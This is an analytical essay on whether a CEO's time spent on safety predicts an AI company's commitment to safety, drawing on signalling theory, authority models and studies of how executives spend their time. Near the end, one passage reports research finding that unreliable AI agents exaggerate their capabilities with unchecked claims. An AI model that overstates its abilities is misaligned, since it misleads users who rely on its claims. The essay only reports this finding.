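# Does founder or CEO time allocation to safety work predict how seriously an AI company treats safety?

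## What the question asks

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and largely decide for themselves how to test them, what safeguards to add and when to release them. Regulators, customers, investors and prospective employees want to know how seriously a given company takes the risk that its systems will do harm. They cannot see this directly, so they look for clues, and an obvious one is how much of the working week the founder or chief executive spends on safety.

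In March 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the company's safety and security teams. He wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres.

This may well be some evidence that OpenAI now cares less about safety, but it isn't proof. Direct oversight means that the head of a team reports directly to the chief executive. A change in that reporting line doesn't show how many hours Altman spent with those teams before, how many he will spend with them now, or what OpenAI will do the next time a safety concern conflicts with a launch date.

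### Time, attention, commitment and outcomes

Time allocation is the share of a leader's working hours that goes to an activity. A chief executive who spends six hours of a sixty-hour week on safety work has a share of one tenth. Safety work is activity that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, through research, testing, safeguards, security, and decisions on release. Two honest people could get quite different totals from the same diary because some activities are hard to classify. A call with a regulator might be safety work or lobbying, and a meeting about whether a model is ready to ship is both safety work and product work.

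Leadership attention covers whatever senior leaders notice, discuss and decide on, not just the hours they spend. A leader who reads one page of test results and cancels a launch has given safety a great deal of attention in ten minutes. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of a strong safety culture, in which safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance". By that standard, a quiet week may warrant very little. The same paper mentions a rule at OpenAI, as of 2024, that let safety researchers fast-track information to leadership if a severe risk developed quickly. Such a channel can go unused for months and still be the most important way to bring safety issues to a chief executive's attention.

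Outsiders usually have to use agendas or public statements to infer how much attention leaders give to safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are published rules linking dangerous capabilities in a company's models to safeguards or limits on release. One criterion was "tone from the top". Anthropic, xAI and G42 each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. xAI earned its score with a declaration that it "seriously considers safety and security" as it develops its models, a sentence any company could write regardless of how its leaders spend their time.

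For the question to be worth asking, "seriously" has to mean commitment, which is a company's readiness to accept costs or delay for the sake of safety. Commitment is a property of the company, not of its founder or CEO. It is also distinct from safety outcomes, which are measured results such as injuries, deaths, recalls, incidents or a model's behaviour in tests.

The time a chief executive spends on safety can easily differ from the company's commitment to it, and neither guarantees a safe outcome. One chief executive might spend two days a week with the safety team, know the test results in detail and want to delay a new model by three months. Then a rival launches, money runs short, investors insist on a release, and the model ships on schedule. Another chief executive might meet the safety team once a month but give its head the power to stop a release, which the head uses. The first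 company would rank higher on executive time, but the second would show more commitment. Even so, the rushed model could prove harmless, and the delayed one could fail in a way that no test caught.

Writers on AI governance sometimes treat the time leaders spend as part of their commitment. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of recommended practices, describes leadership commitment as achieved by dedicating managers' time and effort to ethics principles and governance structures, and by including responsible AI in, for example, executives' performance reviews. That is reasonable advice to a manager, but using it as a definition would guarantee a link between time and commitment before anyone examined the evidence.

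### Prediction, causation and what can confuse them

One thing predicts another if knowing the first helps you guess the second. For example, a full car park at a company's headquarters on a Sunday predicts a product launch, but paying staff to park there wouldn't bring the launch forward. Leaders' hours might similarly be a useful sign of commitment to safety without helping to produce it.

Hours would then be a proxy, something observable that people use in place of something they cannot observe directly. A proxy can be rough and still be worth having, but it does need to add to what one already knows. Someone who has read a company's safety framework and followed its record of delayed releases has a fairly good picture already, and the chief executive's diary is only worth asking for if it would change that picture. (Whether hours also amount to a costly signal, an action that a committed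 company can afford more easily than an uncommitted one, is a further matter.)

The usual problem is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the proxy and the outcome and can make them move together. Competition is the most plausible one here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. Suppose a company starts to fall behind. Its chief executive spends less time on safety in order to raise money and sign deals, and its managers shorten the testing period. The chief executive's hours on safety and the company's commitment to it both fall, but the drop in hours did not cause the shorter tests.

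Experimental evidence offers some support for part of this story. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Those who were behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Because participants weren't running companies or dividing up a working week, the experiment only tests whether falling behind leads to risk-taking. It is still a guess that falling behind also affects how leaders spend their time.

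A confounder weakens a causal claim more than a predictive one. If falling behind competitors reliably reduces both a leader's hours on safety and the company's commitment to it, then a drop in hours still predicts weaker commitment, even though restoring the hours would not restore the commitment. The prediction fails when hours change for some other reason, such as a new manager competently taking over the work.

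Trouble at a company can also cause its chief executive to spend more time on safety. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. (Companies use "responsible AI" mainly for work on fairness, bias and ethics.) All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, and one said the push for change usually comes "when something bad happens". If chief executives behave like that, a sudden jump in their safety hours may mean that something has just gone badly wrong, and an outsider could mistake it for a good sign.

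### Three versions of the question

For someone choosing between employers or suppliers, the question is whether companies whose leaders give a larger share of their time to safety also show more commitment to it. Even with perfect diaries of leaders' time, the main difficulty is that there are few companies to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), one of the main sets of public ratings, grades nine. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. With nine companies, it would have to reach about 0.67 to pass the usual 5% test for distinguishing a real link from chance. Few relationships in the study of organisations are that strong, so a real but moderate link between leaders' time and commitment could exist and still fail the test.

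News like the report about Altman raises another version of the question, which is whether a company's commitment to safety changes when its leader's share of time does. Following a single company has an advantage, because its history, its legal form and often its founders stay the same, but other things change. According to The Information, on the day Altman told staff about his new role, he also told them that OpenAI had completed the initial development of its next major model and would wind down its video app, Sora, which employees had complained was a drain on computing resources. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported a further change in July 2026, when OpenAI was merging its safety and research groups under a new vice-president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. If OpenAI had become visibly more or less careful by the autumn,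 it would be very hard to say how much of the difference was due to how the chief executive spent his time.

The two versions can have opposite answers. Suppose the leader of company A normally spends a fifth of the week on safety, the leader of company B spends a twentieth, and A is the more careful company. Across the two companies, more hours go with more commitment. Suppose also that both leaders put in extra hours after an embarrassing failure, and that failures tend to follow months of cutting corners. Within each company, the months with the most safety hours then come soon after the careless ones. Someone who concluded from comparing A and B that more hours are a good sign would misread the changes within either company.

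A third question, which matters to boards and regulators, is whether making a leader spend more time on safety would improve safety. This is a causal question, and neither kind of correlation can settle it. Answering it would take something like an experiment, or an outside event that changed leaders' hours but nothing else about the company. There is also reason to doubt that a correlation would hold once boards or regulators acted on it. Choosing to attend the weekly safety review is evidence of a leader's priorities, but a leader who attends because the board requires it may not be paying attention.

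The hours a chief executive spends on safety could be worth increasing even if they don't predict how seriously the company treats it. If every chief executive in the industry spent exactly 5% of the week on safety, no one could use that figure to tell the companies apart, but raising it to 10% might help all of them.

### The companies and their leaders

Most of the leading developers have a founder in charge. Altman co-founded OpenAI. Anthropic's founders include Dario Amodei, its chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and two senior researchers, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists all four as signatories of a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Meta, Elon Musk founded xAI, and Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

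At Google, it is not obvious whose hours should count. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-founded DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, but he reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's CEO, who founded neither company. Hassabis is closer to the models, while Pichai has more say over what Google can delay.

Founders lead so many AI companies that the industry has almost no companies led by hired executives to compare them with.

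### What research exists on AI companies

No published study appears to have measured how AI company leaders divide their time and compared it with their companies' commitment to safety or safety outcomes. A small body of work, mostly interviews, covers related questions.

The most authoritative statement on the subject comes from Bengio and colleagues, who write that culture, leadership structure and incentives affect risk management "in various ways", and that leaders' commitment and people's incentives are "often relevant" to how a company's risk policies turn out in practice. This wording is cautious and doesn't mention how many hours leaders spend on safety. They give little support for it, citing one reference for the claim about culture and structure and none for the claim about leadership commitment.

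The single reference is *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), by Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 19 organisations in late 2019. The researchers interviewed people they could reach, not a representative sample. Those people worked on fairness and responsible AI, well before ChatGPT and before any developer had a safety framework. They largely described engaged leadership as something they hoped for in future, and the researchers did not measure its effects. In workshops, groups of practitioners also asked for a veto that nobody could overrule, which would make a team that held it depend much less on how the chief executive spends the week.

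Participants interviewed by Wang and colleagues thought that senior people have "some, but not full, power" to raise the priority of responsible AI. One person's wishes had been enough when that person had sufficient power, when the company was hierarchical, or when it was small and its leaders agreed on the mission. One chief executive came back inspired from FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability. But ten of the 16 participants described responsible AI as secondary to a useful product and financial success. If this pattern holds at the large AI developers, a leader's attention should matter most where a founder can decide alone, and hours spent on safety should be a poorer guide to a company's priorities where investors or a parent company make the final decision. This is a conjecture from a few interviews, mostly with people outside those companies.

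One participant's employer was working on responsible AI but would not talk about it publicly, for fear that critics would find fault with the effort. Anyone who judged that company by what its leaders say would think it indifferent. The opposite error, believing a company takes responsible AI more seriously than it does, is probably more common. Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson examined the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, using their websites, their technical documents and conversations with the chatbots. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes "a striking disconnect" between what the firms say about responsible AI and what they do. The study compared words with practice and did not measure how anyone spent their time.

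A proper test would also need a good measure of commitment to safety, which is nearly as scarce as the diaries. Bengio and colleagues note that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and companies disclose little.

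## Why a leader's time might reveal priorities, and why it might not

An accurate record of a chief executive's week would help someone judge how seriously the company treats safety only if the leader's hours reflect what the leader cares about, the leader's attention affects the company's decisions, and employees follow the example they see the leader set. All three are plausible, though research on organisations also gives reasons to doubt them.

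### From hours to decisions

A chief executive can hire more engineers and buy more chips, but has a limited number of working hours. Time spent in safety reviews is taken from investors, customers and the product, so how leaders divide their time shows what they were willing to give up. A written list of priorities can put safety first without requiring them to give up anything.

The best-known account of how attention turns into decisions is William Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Joseph and colleagues, 2024) describes it as influential in strategy research. Ocasio built on Herbert Simon's 1947 idea that people can consider only a few options and consequences at a time. What a firm does therefore depends on which ones reach its decision-makers. For Ocasio, attention includes noticing, interpreting,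 and spending time and effort on both issues (problems, opportunities and threats) and answers (the proposals and routines a firm has ready).

People who focus on one matter notice and act on it faster, but respond more slowly to everything else. Well-learned tasks, such as changing gear for an experienced driver, are a partial exception because they need little attention. Deciding whether to release a model with unfamiliar abilities needs deliberate thought, and a chief executive who has spent the month on chip supply has less attention left for a worrying test result.

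Ocasio also argues that where people meet, how long they have and what is on the agenda affect which problems they take up. A two-hour release meeting that leaves safety for the last ten minutes will probably produce a different decision from one that opens with it, even if the chief executive sits through both.

There is less evidence that a leader's use of time influences staff. Employees can see which projects get the boss's time, and may reasonably guess that those projects lead to promotion. Ocasio counts such unwritten lessons about how to succeed among a firm's "rules of the game", but he doesn't test whether staff copy their leaders. He cites experiments on littering, in which Robert Cialdini and his collaborators found that people dropped less litter in clean places than in dirty ones. People also dropped less after watching someone else litter in an otherwise clean place, presumably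 because the sight reminded them of the rule against it. So people responded to small visible cues, but they didn't simply copy the person they had watched.

Ocasio's theory also contains two objections to using a leader's hours as a proxy for a company's priorities. One is that attention is spread across the firm. He quotes Simon's description of major decisions that no board or officer made, and that instead "evolved through the interactions of many decisions" by individuals and committees. In a company with thousands of employees, the chief executive's diary covers a small part of those interactions.

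The other objection is that attention depends more on circumstances than on character. Ocasio expects the same person to focus on different things in different situations, so if a leader spends much more time on safety after a failure, the change may reveal little about the leader.

### When staying away gives the safety team more power

A leader who spends little time on safety may have delegated it to someone capable. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who has the right to overrule a subordinate often won't, because the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same thing.

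Their model has one boss and one subordinate, who must choose among projects that neither yet understands. By making some effort, the boss has probability *E* of learning what all the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves whatever he proposes, since choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

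As an invented example, suppose a head of safety understands the test results 90% of the time and a busy chief executive understands them 20% of the time (*E*). The head of safety then decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If the chief executive starts coming to every meeting and *E* rises to 70%, the figure falls to 27%. It would fall further still because the head of safety's gain from extra effort is also proportional to (1 − *E*), so there is less reason to work through the weekend on a recommendation when the chief executive has probably already decided.

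Whether this is bad for safety depends on what the two of them want. The boss's expected payoff in the model, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

where *B* is what she gains from her favourite project and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. When *α* is close to 1, she loses little by leaving things to a well-informed subordinate. When *α* is low, her involvement changes the result a great deal, and in the direction she prefers. So if a chief executive cares less about safety than the head of safety does, more executive hours in safety meetings can make the company less careful. An outsider would see only a leader who was devoting a lot of time to safety.

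An overloaded boss gives real authority to whoever brings the proposal, so a leader's absence is not in itself a good sign for safety. If the product team brings the proposal and puts the test results in an appendix, the product team has that authority. Aghion and Tirole add that urgency has the same effect, because the boss has no time to investigate. AI companies make many release decisions in a hurry. Interpreting a low number of hours requires knowing who writes the recommendation that the chief executive signs.

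Two chief executives could also spend the same amount of time with their safety teams and learn very different amounts. In the model, a subordinate whose aims are far from the boss's may withhold information because he fears how she will use it, while one with similar aims may share more because he reports to her.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. If so, a chief executive who badly wants a release can overrule a head of safety who has the power to stop it. This is presumably why the practitioners who spoke to Rakova and colleagues wanted a veto nobody could overrule. When a chief executive spends little time on safety, that is reassuring mainly if the head of safety has already said no to something important and the decision stood.

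### Effort moves to what people measure

Even if a leader's hours are a fair guide to priorities today, they might stop being one once raters or regulators start counting them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes the answers.

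In the model, when the burden of effort depends only on the total attention a person supplies, a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. If the neglected tasks matter and no one can measure them, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

A chief executive's attendance at a weekly safety review is easy to count. Asking an awkward question at that review, or telling investors that a product will be late, is much harder to count and probably worth more. A rating that rewarded attendance would lead executives to attend more reviews and do less of this other work.

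Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can increase effort on a hard-to-measure task by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. For an AI company, that might mean having someone other than the chief executive raise money. They also find that when an employer can divide tasks between two people, it should give the easily measured ones to one person and the hard-to-measure ones to the other, even if the two are equally able. Revenue is easier to measure than safety, so the model supports having a separate head of safety whose pay doesn't depend on sales. If a company followed this advice, its chief executive would spend less time on safety, but its incentives would be better, other things equal. A change like the one Altman announced in March 2026 can be read in this generous way only if the person who takes over the safety work can delay a launch.

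In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the offices, committees and policies outsiders expect because these bring legitimacy, and often keep them separate from the daily work. AI companies could easily do this. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, the leading developers write their own safety commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them unilaterally, and no forum requires them to justify their safety decisions. This doesn't prove that the commitments are empty, but under these conditions an empty commitment could last a long time, and so could a weekly hour between the chief executive and the safety team that had no effect on the company's work.

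### When an action separates the committed from the rest

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. They can see some attributes that the applicant cannot change, such as age, and others that the applicant can change by spending money or effort, such as education. Spence calls the first kind indices and the second kind signals. For an AI company, whether the chief executive is a founder is an index, since nobody can become a founder later to look good, while the time that person gives to safety is a signal.

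Employers can use a signal to tell applicants apart only if it costs less for the more productive ones. Otherwise, everyone facing the same wages invests in it equally. In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 unit and able workers produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less able 1 and the able ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able get no education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the able get *y*\* units if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2.

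If the requirement *y*\* is 1.5, a less able worker who gets the education is left with 0.5, which is worse than the 1 available without it, while an able worker is left with 1.25. If the requirement is 0.8, less able workers keep 1.2, so everybody qualifies and employers learn nothing. If it is 2.5, nobody gets the education. Education doesn't raise anyone's output in this example, and it is informative only when able workers gain by getting it and less able workers would lose.

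*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper on how AI affects people's ability to trust one another, states that an action distinguishes two types of actor only if it brings a net gain to one and a net loss to the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a model for extra tests costs any AI company $100 million in sales. A company committed to safety values the harm it may avoid at $60 million, so its net cost is $40 million. An uncommitted company values it at $5 million, so its net cost is $95 million. If a reputation for caution is worth $70 million in contracts, only the committed company delays. If the reputation is worth $120 million, both delay, and an observer can't tell them apart. An expensive action can therefore be a poor signal if the reward for looking good is large enough.

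Employers in Spence's model find out fairly soon how productive each new worker is and correct their beliefs. But someone who wrongly thinks that an AI company is committed to safety may not find out for years, because serious accidents are rare and a careless company can avoid them by luck. Spence also assumed that job seekers enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honesty, whereas the leading AI companies are few and release models often. Observers can therefore keep a record of these companies' past promises to help them judge new ones.

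### *Decoding Intentions* and what followed

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, brought this line of thought to AI policy. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, while Helen Toner was also on OpenAI's board. Their definition of a costly signal differs a little from Spence's. It is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down or failing to keep a promise. They describe four ways for a signal to be costly:

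- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before release.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due later, as with a programme of continuing checks on AI systems.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover some of them over time depending on what it does. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is one of their examples.

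The report applies these to military AI, to governments' promises about AI and democracy, and to companies' decisions about releasing language models, including Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude. Most of its advice is for governments. It warns that signals can be noisy or unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from states. Owen Daniels returned to the subject two months later in *Costly signaling* (2023), an article about President Biden's executive order on AI.

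A chief executive's hours don't fit neatly into the four categories. Hours already worked are a sunk cost, and a standing weekly meeting resembles a series of instalments. A public promise to spend a day a week on safety would tie the leader's hands if other people could find out when the leader broke it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four categories to examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are pessimistic about sunk costs and instalments because an aggressive state has at least as much to gain from looking restrained as a restrained one does, since being left alone gives it the chance to dominate later. It will therefore willingly accept the same losses and wait. They also point out that a state's behaviour under today's constraints may be a poor guide to its behaviour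 after a large gain in power, and that its intentions change when its leaders are replaced or change their minds.

These arguments only partly apply to companies. A company that breaks its word still has to deal with courts, customers and its own staff, whereas the state in Patell and Guest's hardest case has become too powerful for anyone to punish. But an AI company that isn't committed to safety may well value a good reputation more than one that is, if the reputation keeps regulators away while it cuts corners. Companies' intentions also change, for example when a chief executive leaves or a large investor arrives. The hours a founder gave to safety two years ago are therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a much more valuable model today.

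### How far should an observer change their mind?

Real signals rarely sort companies perfectly, so it helps to work out how strong a given piece of evidence is. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose there are 100 AI companies, 50 of which are committed to safety. Before learning anything about one of them, an observer should put the chance that it is committed at 50%.

Now suppose that 80% of committed companies claim that their chief executive spends a lot of time on safety, and that 50% of uncommitted companies do too. Then 40 committed companies and 25 uncommitted ones make the claim, so hearing it should raise the probability to 40 out of 65, or about 62%.

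Suppose instead that the company has taken an action that requires sacrifice, and that 70% of committed companies take it but only 10% of uncommitted ones do. Then 35 committed companies and 5 uncommitted ones have taken it, so the probability that this company is committed rises to 35 out of 40, or about 88%. Committed companies take the action less often than they make the claim, but the action is much better evidence because they are 7 times as likely as uncommitted companies to take it and only 1.6 times as likely to make the claim.

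An observer who already knows about the costly action learns little from the claim. If the two are independent within each group of companies, 28 committed companies and 2.5 uncommitted ones would both take the action and make the claim, so hearing the claim raises the probability that a company is committed by four percentage points, to about 92%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a company that has just held back a product is likely to talk about how much its chief executive cares.

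On these figures, 10 committed companies and 25 uncommitted ones don't make the claim, so the probability that a silent company is committed falls from 50% to 29%. That gives every company a good reason to make the claim. If they all do, an observer can learn nothing from it, and the probability that any one of them is committed is back at 50%.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) reaches the same result for AI agents that advertise their abilities. When claims take no effort to make and nobody checks them, unreliable agents make the same claims as reliable ones, and users can do no better than treat them all alike. Users can identify honest claims when agents would lose more than they gain by exaggerating. If nobody can devise a credible check, the problem may have no solution.

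Claims about a chief executive's hours are similarly easy to make, and because the diary is private, exaggerations are unlikely to be discovered. A company's statement that its leader spends a great deal of time on safety therefore deserves no more weight than the 62% claim, and probably less.

Spence names time as one of the costs of signalling, and a leader who cares about safety gives up less by spending an afternoon on it than one who would rather be selling. If an observer could verify the hours, they might find that 60% of committed companies and 30% of uncommitted ones have a chief executive who gives safety at least a tenth of the week. The probability that a company is committed would then rise to 67% if it passed this test, which would be useful but well short of the 88% from the costly action.

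Even if time is measured accurately, leaders' hours may differ only modestly between companies that take safety seriously and those that don't. A chief executive will attend the meeting about a major release whatever its subject, and can call it safety work afterwards. A few hours a week are also a small sacrifice for a good reputation that can bring in contracts, so leaders in both groups may put in the hours, just as both groups of workers in Spence's model get the required education when the requirement is set too low. And some leaders find the subject interesting. Spence noted that how hard a signal is to acquire can depend on one kind of ability and not another. Here, the hours may reflect the leader's curiosity, when the observer wants to know about the company's willingness to lose money.

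Timing also matters. In the month after a public failure, perhaps 90% of chief executives in both groups would spend long hours on safety. The ratio is then 1, so even a perfectly accurate diary leaves the observer's estimate at 50%.

Hours spent on safety would be better evidence if they came with a record of what the leader gave up for them. A chief executive who cancels a week of investor meetings to go through test results has given up something that a less committed rival would be reluctant to give up. How the information becomes public also matters. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) distinguishes deliberate signals from natural by-products of a company's work, and asks how a signal loses its meaning once companies know what it is for. An ordinary work calendar that emerges in a lawsuit is a by-product, since nobody filled it in to impress the public.

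A calendar that a company chooses to publish is more doubtful evidence, especially if the company releases only the months that make it look good. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds a similar problem between two competing AI developers. If one selectively discloses evidence to make a danger look more severe, the other can lose trust in the evidence they share. Publishing the full calendar would avoid this problem, but it would also reveal the company's negotiations and security meetings. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists this tension between transparency, privacy and security among the costs of signalling. Even an honest company therefore has a legitimate reason to keep its leader's calendar private.

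## How leaders' time and attention are measured

Chief executives sometimes let researchers study how they spend their working week. None of the main studies was about AI companies or measured how much time leaders gave to safety, but anyone who wanted that figure would have to use one of the same methods and accept its limitations.

### Observation

In 1967 and 1968 Henry Mintzberg, then a doctoral student at MIT, followed five American chief executives for a week each. They ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a technology company and a maker of consumer goods. *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970) describes his method. He kept a timed record of each day, a log of the mail, and a log of conversations that noted who took part, who started each one and its purpose. The research led to his book *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973).

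Earlier researchers had managers tick boxes on diary forms. Mintzberg complained that these forms showed where managers had been and with whom, but never what they had talked about. Researchers also had to know what managers do before they could design the boxes. Mintzberg therefore developed his categories as he watched managers, then tidied them and coded everything again.

Over 202 hours, scheduled meetings took 59% of the executives' time and desk work 22%. About half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and one eighteen-minute meeting between two people covered fifteen topics. Mintzberg wanted to describe a type of job rather than compare the people doing it, so he didn't examine whether any of these patterns were associated with better results.

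Even an observer in the room misses things. Mintzberg heard only one end of telephone calls and was absent for evening work and some confidential meetings. He asked the executives to summarize what he had missed in a sentence or two, so part of his record is their own account. He thought his presence had changed little, because executives arrange most meetings well in advance. That seems right for a general study of how managers work, but a chief executive who knew that the observer was counting safety hours could easily add a few more.

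Tengblad (2000), in *Continuity and change in managerial work*, combined observation with diaries. Eight Swedish chief executives recorded their own activities for about four weeks, except on 26 of the 159 working days, when Tengblad accompanied them and kept the record himself. He noted an average of 27 activities a day, while the executives filled in an average of eight forms, mainly because they grouped short tasks together. Both methods gave much the same overall division of time, which suggests that self-recording can measure shares of time fairly well but misses brief exchanges.

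Some of the executives preferred Tengblad to observe them when they had few outside visits. While he observed them, they spent 43% of their time in their own offices, compared with 31% over the whole study. He also doubted that any of them would have tolerated being observed for more than a week. An AI company can take months to test and release a model, so a week of observation might fall entirely before or after the difficult decisions.

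### Diaries kept by assistants

Assistants can keep records for much longer. For a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* study by Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria, the assistants of 27 chief executives of large companies coded their bosses' time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks. According to MGMA, an association of medical practice managers, the assistants checked their coding with the chief executives, and the records covered more than 60,000 hours.

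Moore (2018), in *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time Management*, reports that executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings. They spent 36% of their time reacting to events and 43% on an agenda they had set at the start of each quarter, though the share spent on the agenda varied a lot among executives. If leaders' hours reflect their priorities at all, the hours spent on that agenda probably reflect them best. A safety meeting that someone else called after an accident would count as time spent reacting to events.

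All 27 had attended a workshop for new chief executives that Porter and Nohria led. As a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion pointed out, neither they nor Mintzberg's five were a random sample, and both groups are too small to support much statistical analysis. The study therefore describes well how these people worked, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether working that way helped their firms. Assistants also know from the calendar who was in a meeting but, unlike an observer, may have to guess what was discussed.

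### Daily calls, and a link with performance

*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, a sample large enough to look for a link between how executives spent their time and how their firms performed. For one week, researchers telephoned each chief executive or an assistant in the morning to ask about the day's plan and in the evening to ask what had happened. The researchers chose the week, so executives couldn't pick a flattering one, but only 17% of the eligible firms took part.

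For each activity longer than 15 minutes, the researchers recorded its type (such as a meeting or a plant visit), how far ahead the executive had planned it, how many people took part, and which business functions they represented. They then used an algorithm, more often applied to sorting documents by topic, to find activities that tended to appear in the same diaries, and identified two patterns. "Managers" visited plants and met production staff or suppliers one at a time, while "leaders" held larger meetings with senior executives from several functions. Each chief executive received a score from 0 (pure manager) to 1 (pure leader).

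This score predicted how well firms performed. Among firms with the same workforce and capital, a rise of one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between executives, went with about 7% more sales. Firms that went on to hire "leaders" hadn't been improving faster than others beforehand, and the difference appeared only about three years after the appointment, so it's unlikely that success simply produced the behaviour. In 156 firms with separate ratings of management practices, the score still went with higher productivity after the researchers allowed for those ratings. A measure of safety hours would likewise have to predict how seriously a company treats safety better than its published record does alone.

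Bandiera and colleagues could not separate what executives did from traits such as charisma, and they estimate that some firms do better with "managers", so the result doesn't mean that every chief executive should hold bigger meetings. Their explanation for the 7% is that 17% of firms had the wrong type of chief executive for their needs.

For measuring attention to safety, the bigger problem is that the five features don't include the subject of the meeting. If a chief executive met the heads of research, security and legal on Monday to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, and met them again on Tuesday to plan its advertising, both meetings would get the same code. The 15-minute cut-off matters too, because many of the activities Mintzberg saw were shorter than that, and the data would omit a ten-minute decision to cancel a launch.

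Wording can greatly change the answers even to simple questions. Bandiera and colleagues asked whether each activity was a response to an emergency, and found that only 4% of executives' time was spent this way. Porter and Nohria found that 36% was spent reacting to events. The two groups of executives ran different kinds of company, but much of the gap probably arises because "emergency" is a stronger word than "reacting".

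### Estimates, agendas and words

All these methods need a lot of cooperation. Asking leaders how they divide their time is easier, and consultancies such as McKinsey do this in surveys. Bandiera and colleagues point out that leaders answer from long-term memory, without a detailed record. Dario Amodei's public estimate of how he spends his time is the same kind of evidence, as are the shares of meeting time that hospital boards report giving to quality.

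For *A Day in the Life of a Chief Executive*, McCann (1997) shadowed six New Zealand public service chief executives for a day each. McCann compares asking chief executives what they did yesterday to asking people what they ate, because people usually give the answer the questioner expects. If the head of an AI company is asked whether they spend enough time on safety, the expected answer is clearly yes.

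Board agendas don't rely on anyone's memory. A researcher could count the share of items or scheduled minutes that concern safety, and check whether those items come first or last. Planned events seem mostly to happen, since the executives whom Bandiera and colleagues followed cancelled just under 10% of their planned activities. But an agenda shows how much time the chair set aside, not how much the board used, and a heading such as "model update" may not show whether the item concerns safety. Boards also meet infrequently, and AI companies don't normally publish their agendas.

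Text analysis doesn't require leaders' cooperation. Researchers collect chief executives' letters to shareholders, or transcripts of earnings calls, where managers of listed companies present results and answer investment analysts' questions. They then count the words related to a subject, often using software to find other terms that people use in similar contexts. This produces comparable figures for thousands of firms, but it measures the attention leaders display to an audience. A communications department may also have written most of a letter.

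How much managers talk about safety can depend on their audience. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, matched injury records from 11,565 American workplaces, belonging to 1,856 firms, with the number of analysts who followed each firm between 2002 and 2011. They also searched earnings call transcripts for discussion of safety. When more analysts followed a firm, its managers and the analysts were more likely to discuss safety. Someone counting safety words would have concluded that these managers cared more about safety, even though at least part of the difference came from who was listening and asking questions.

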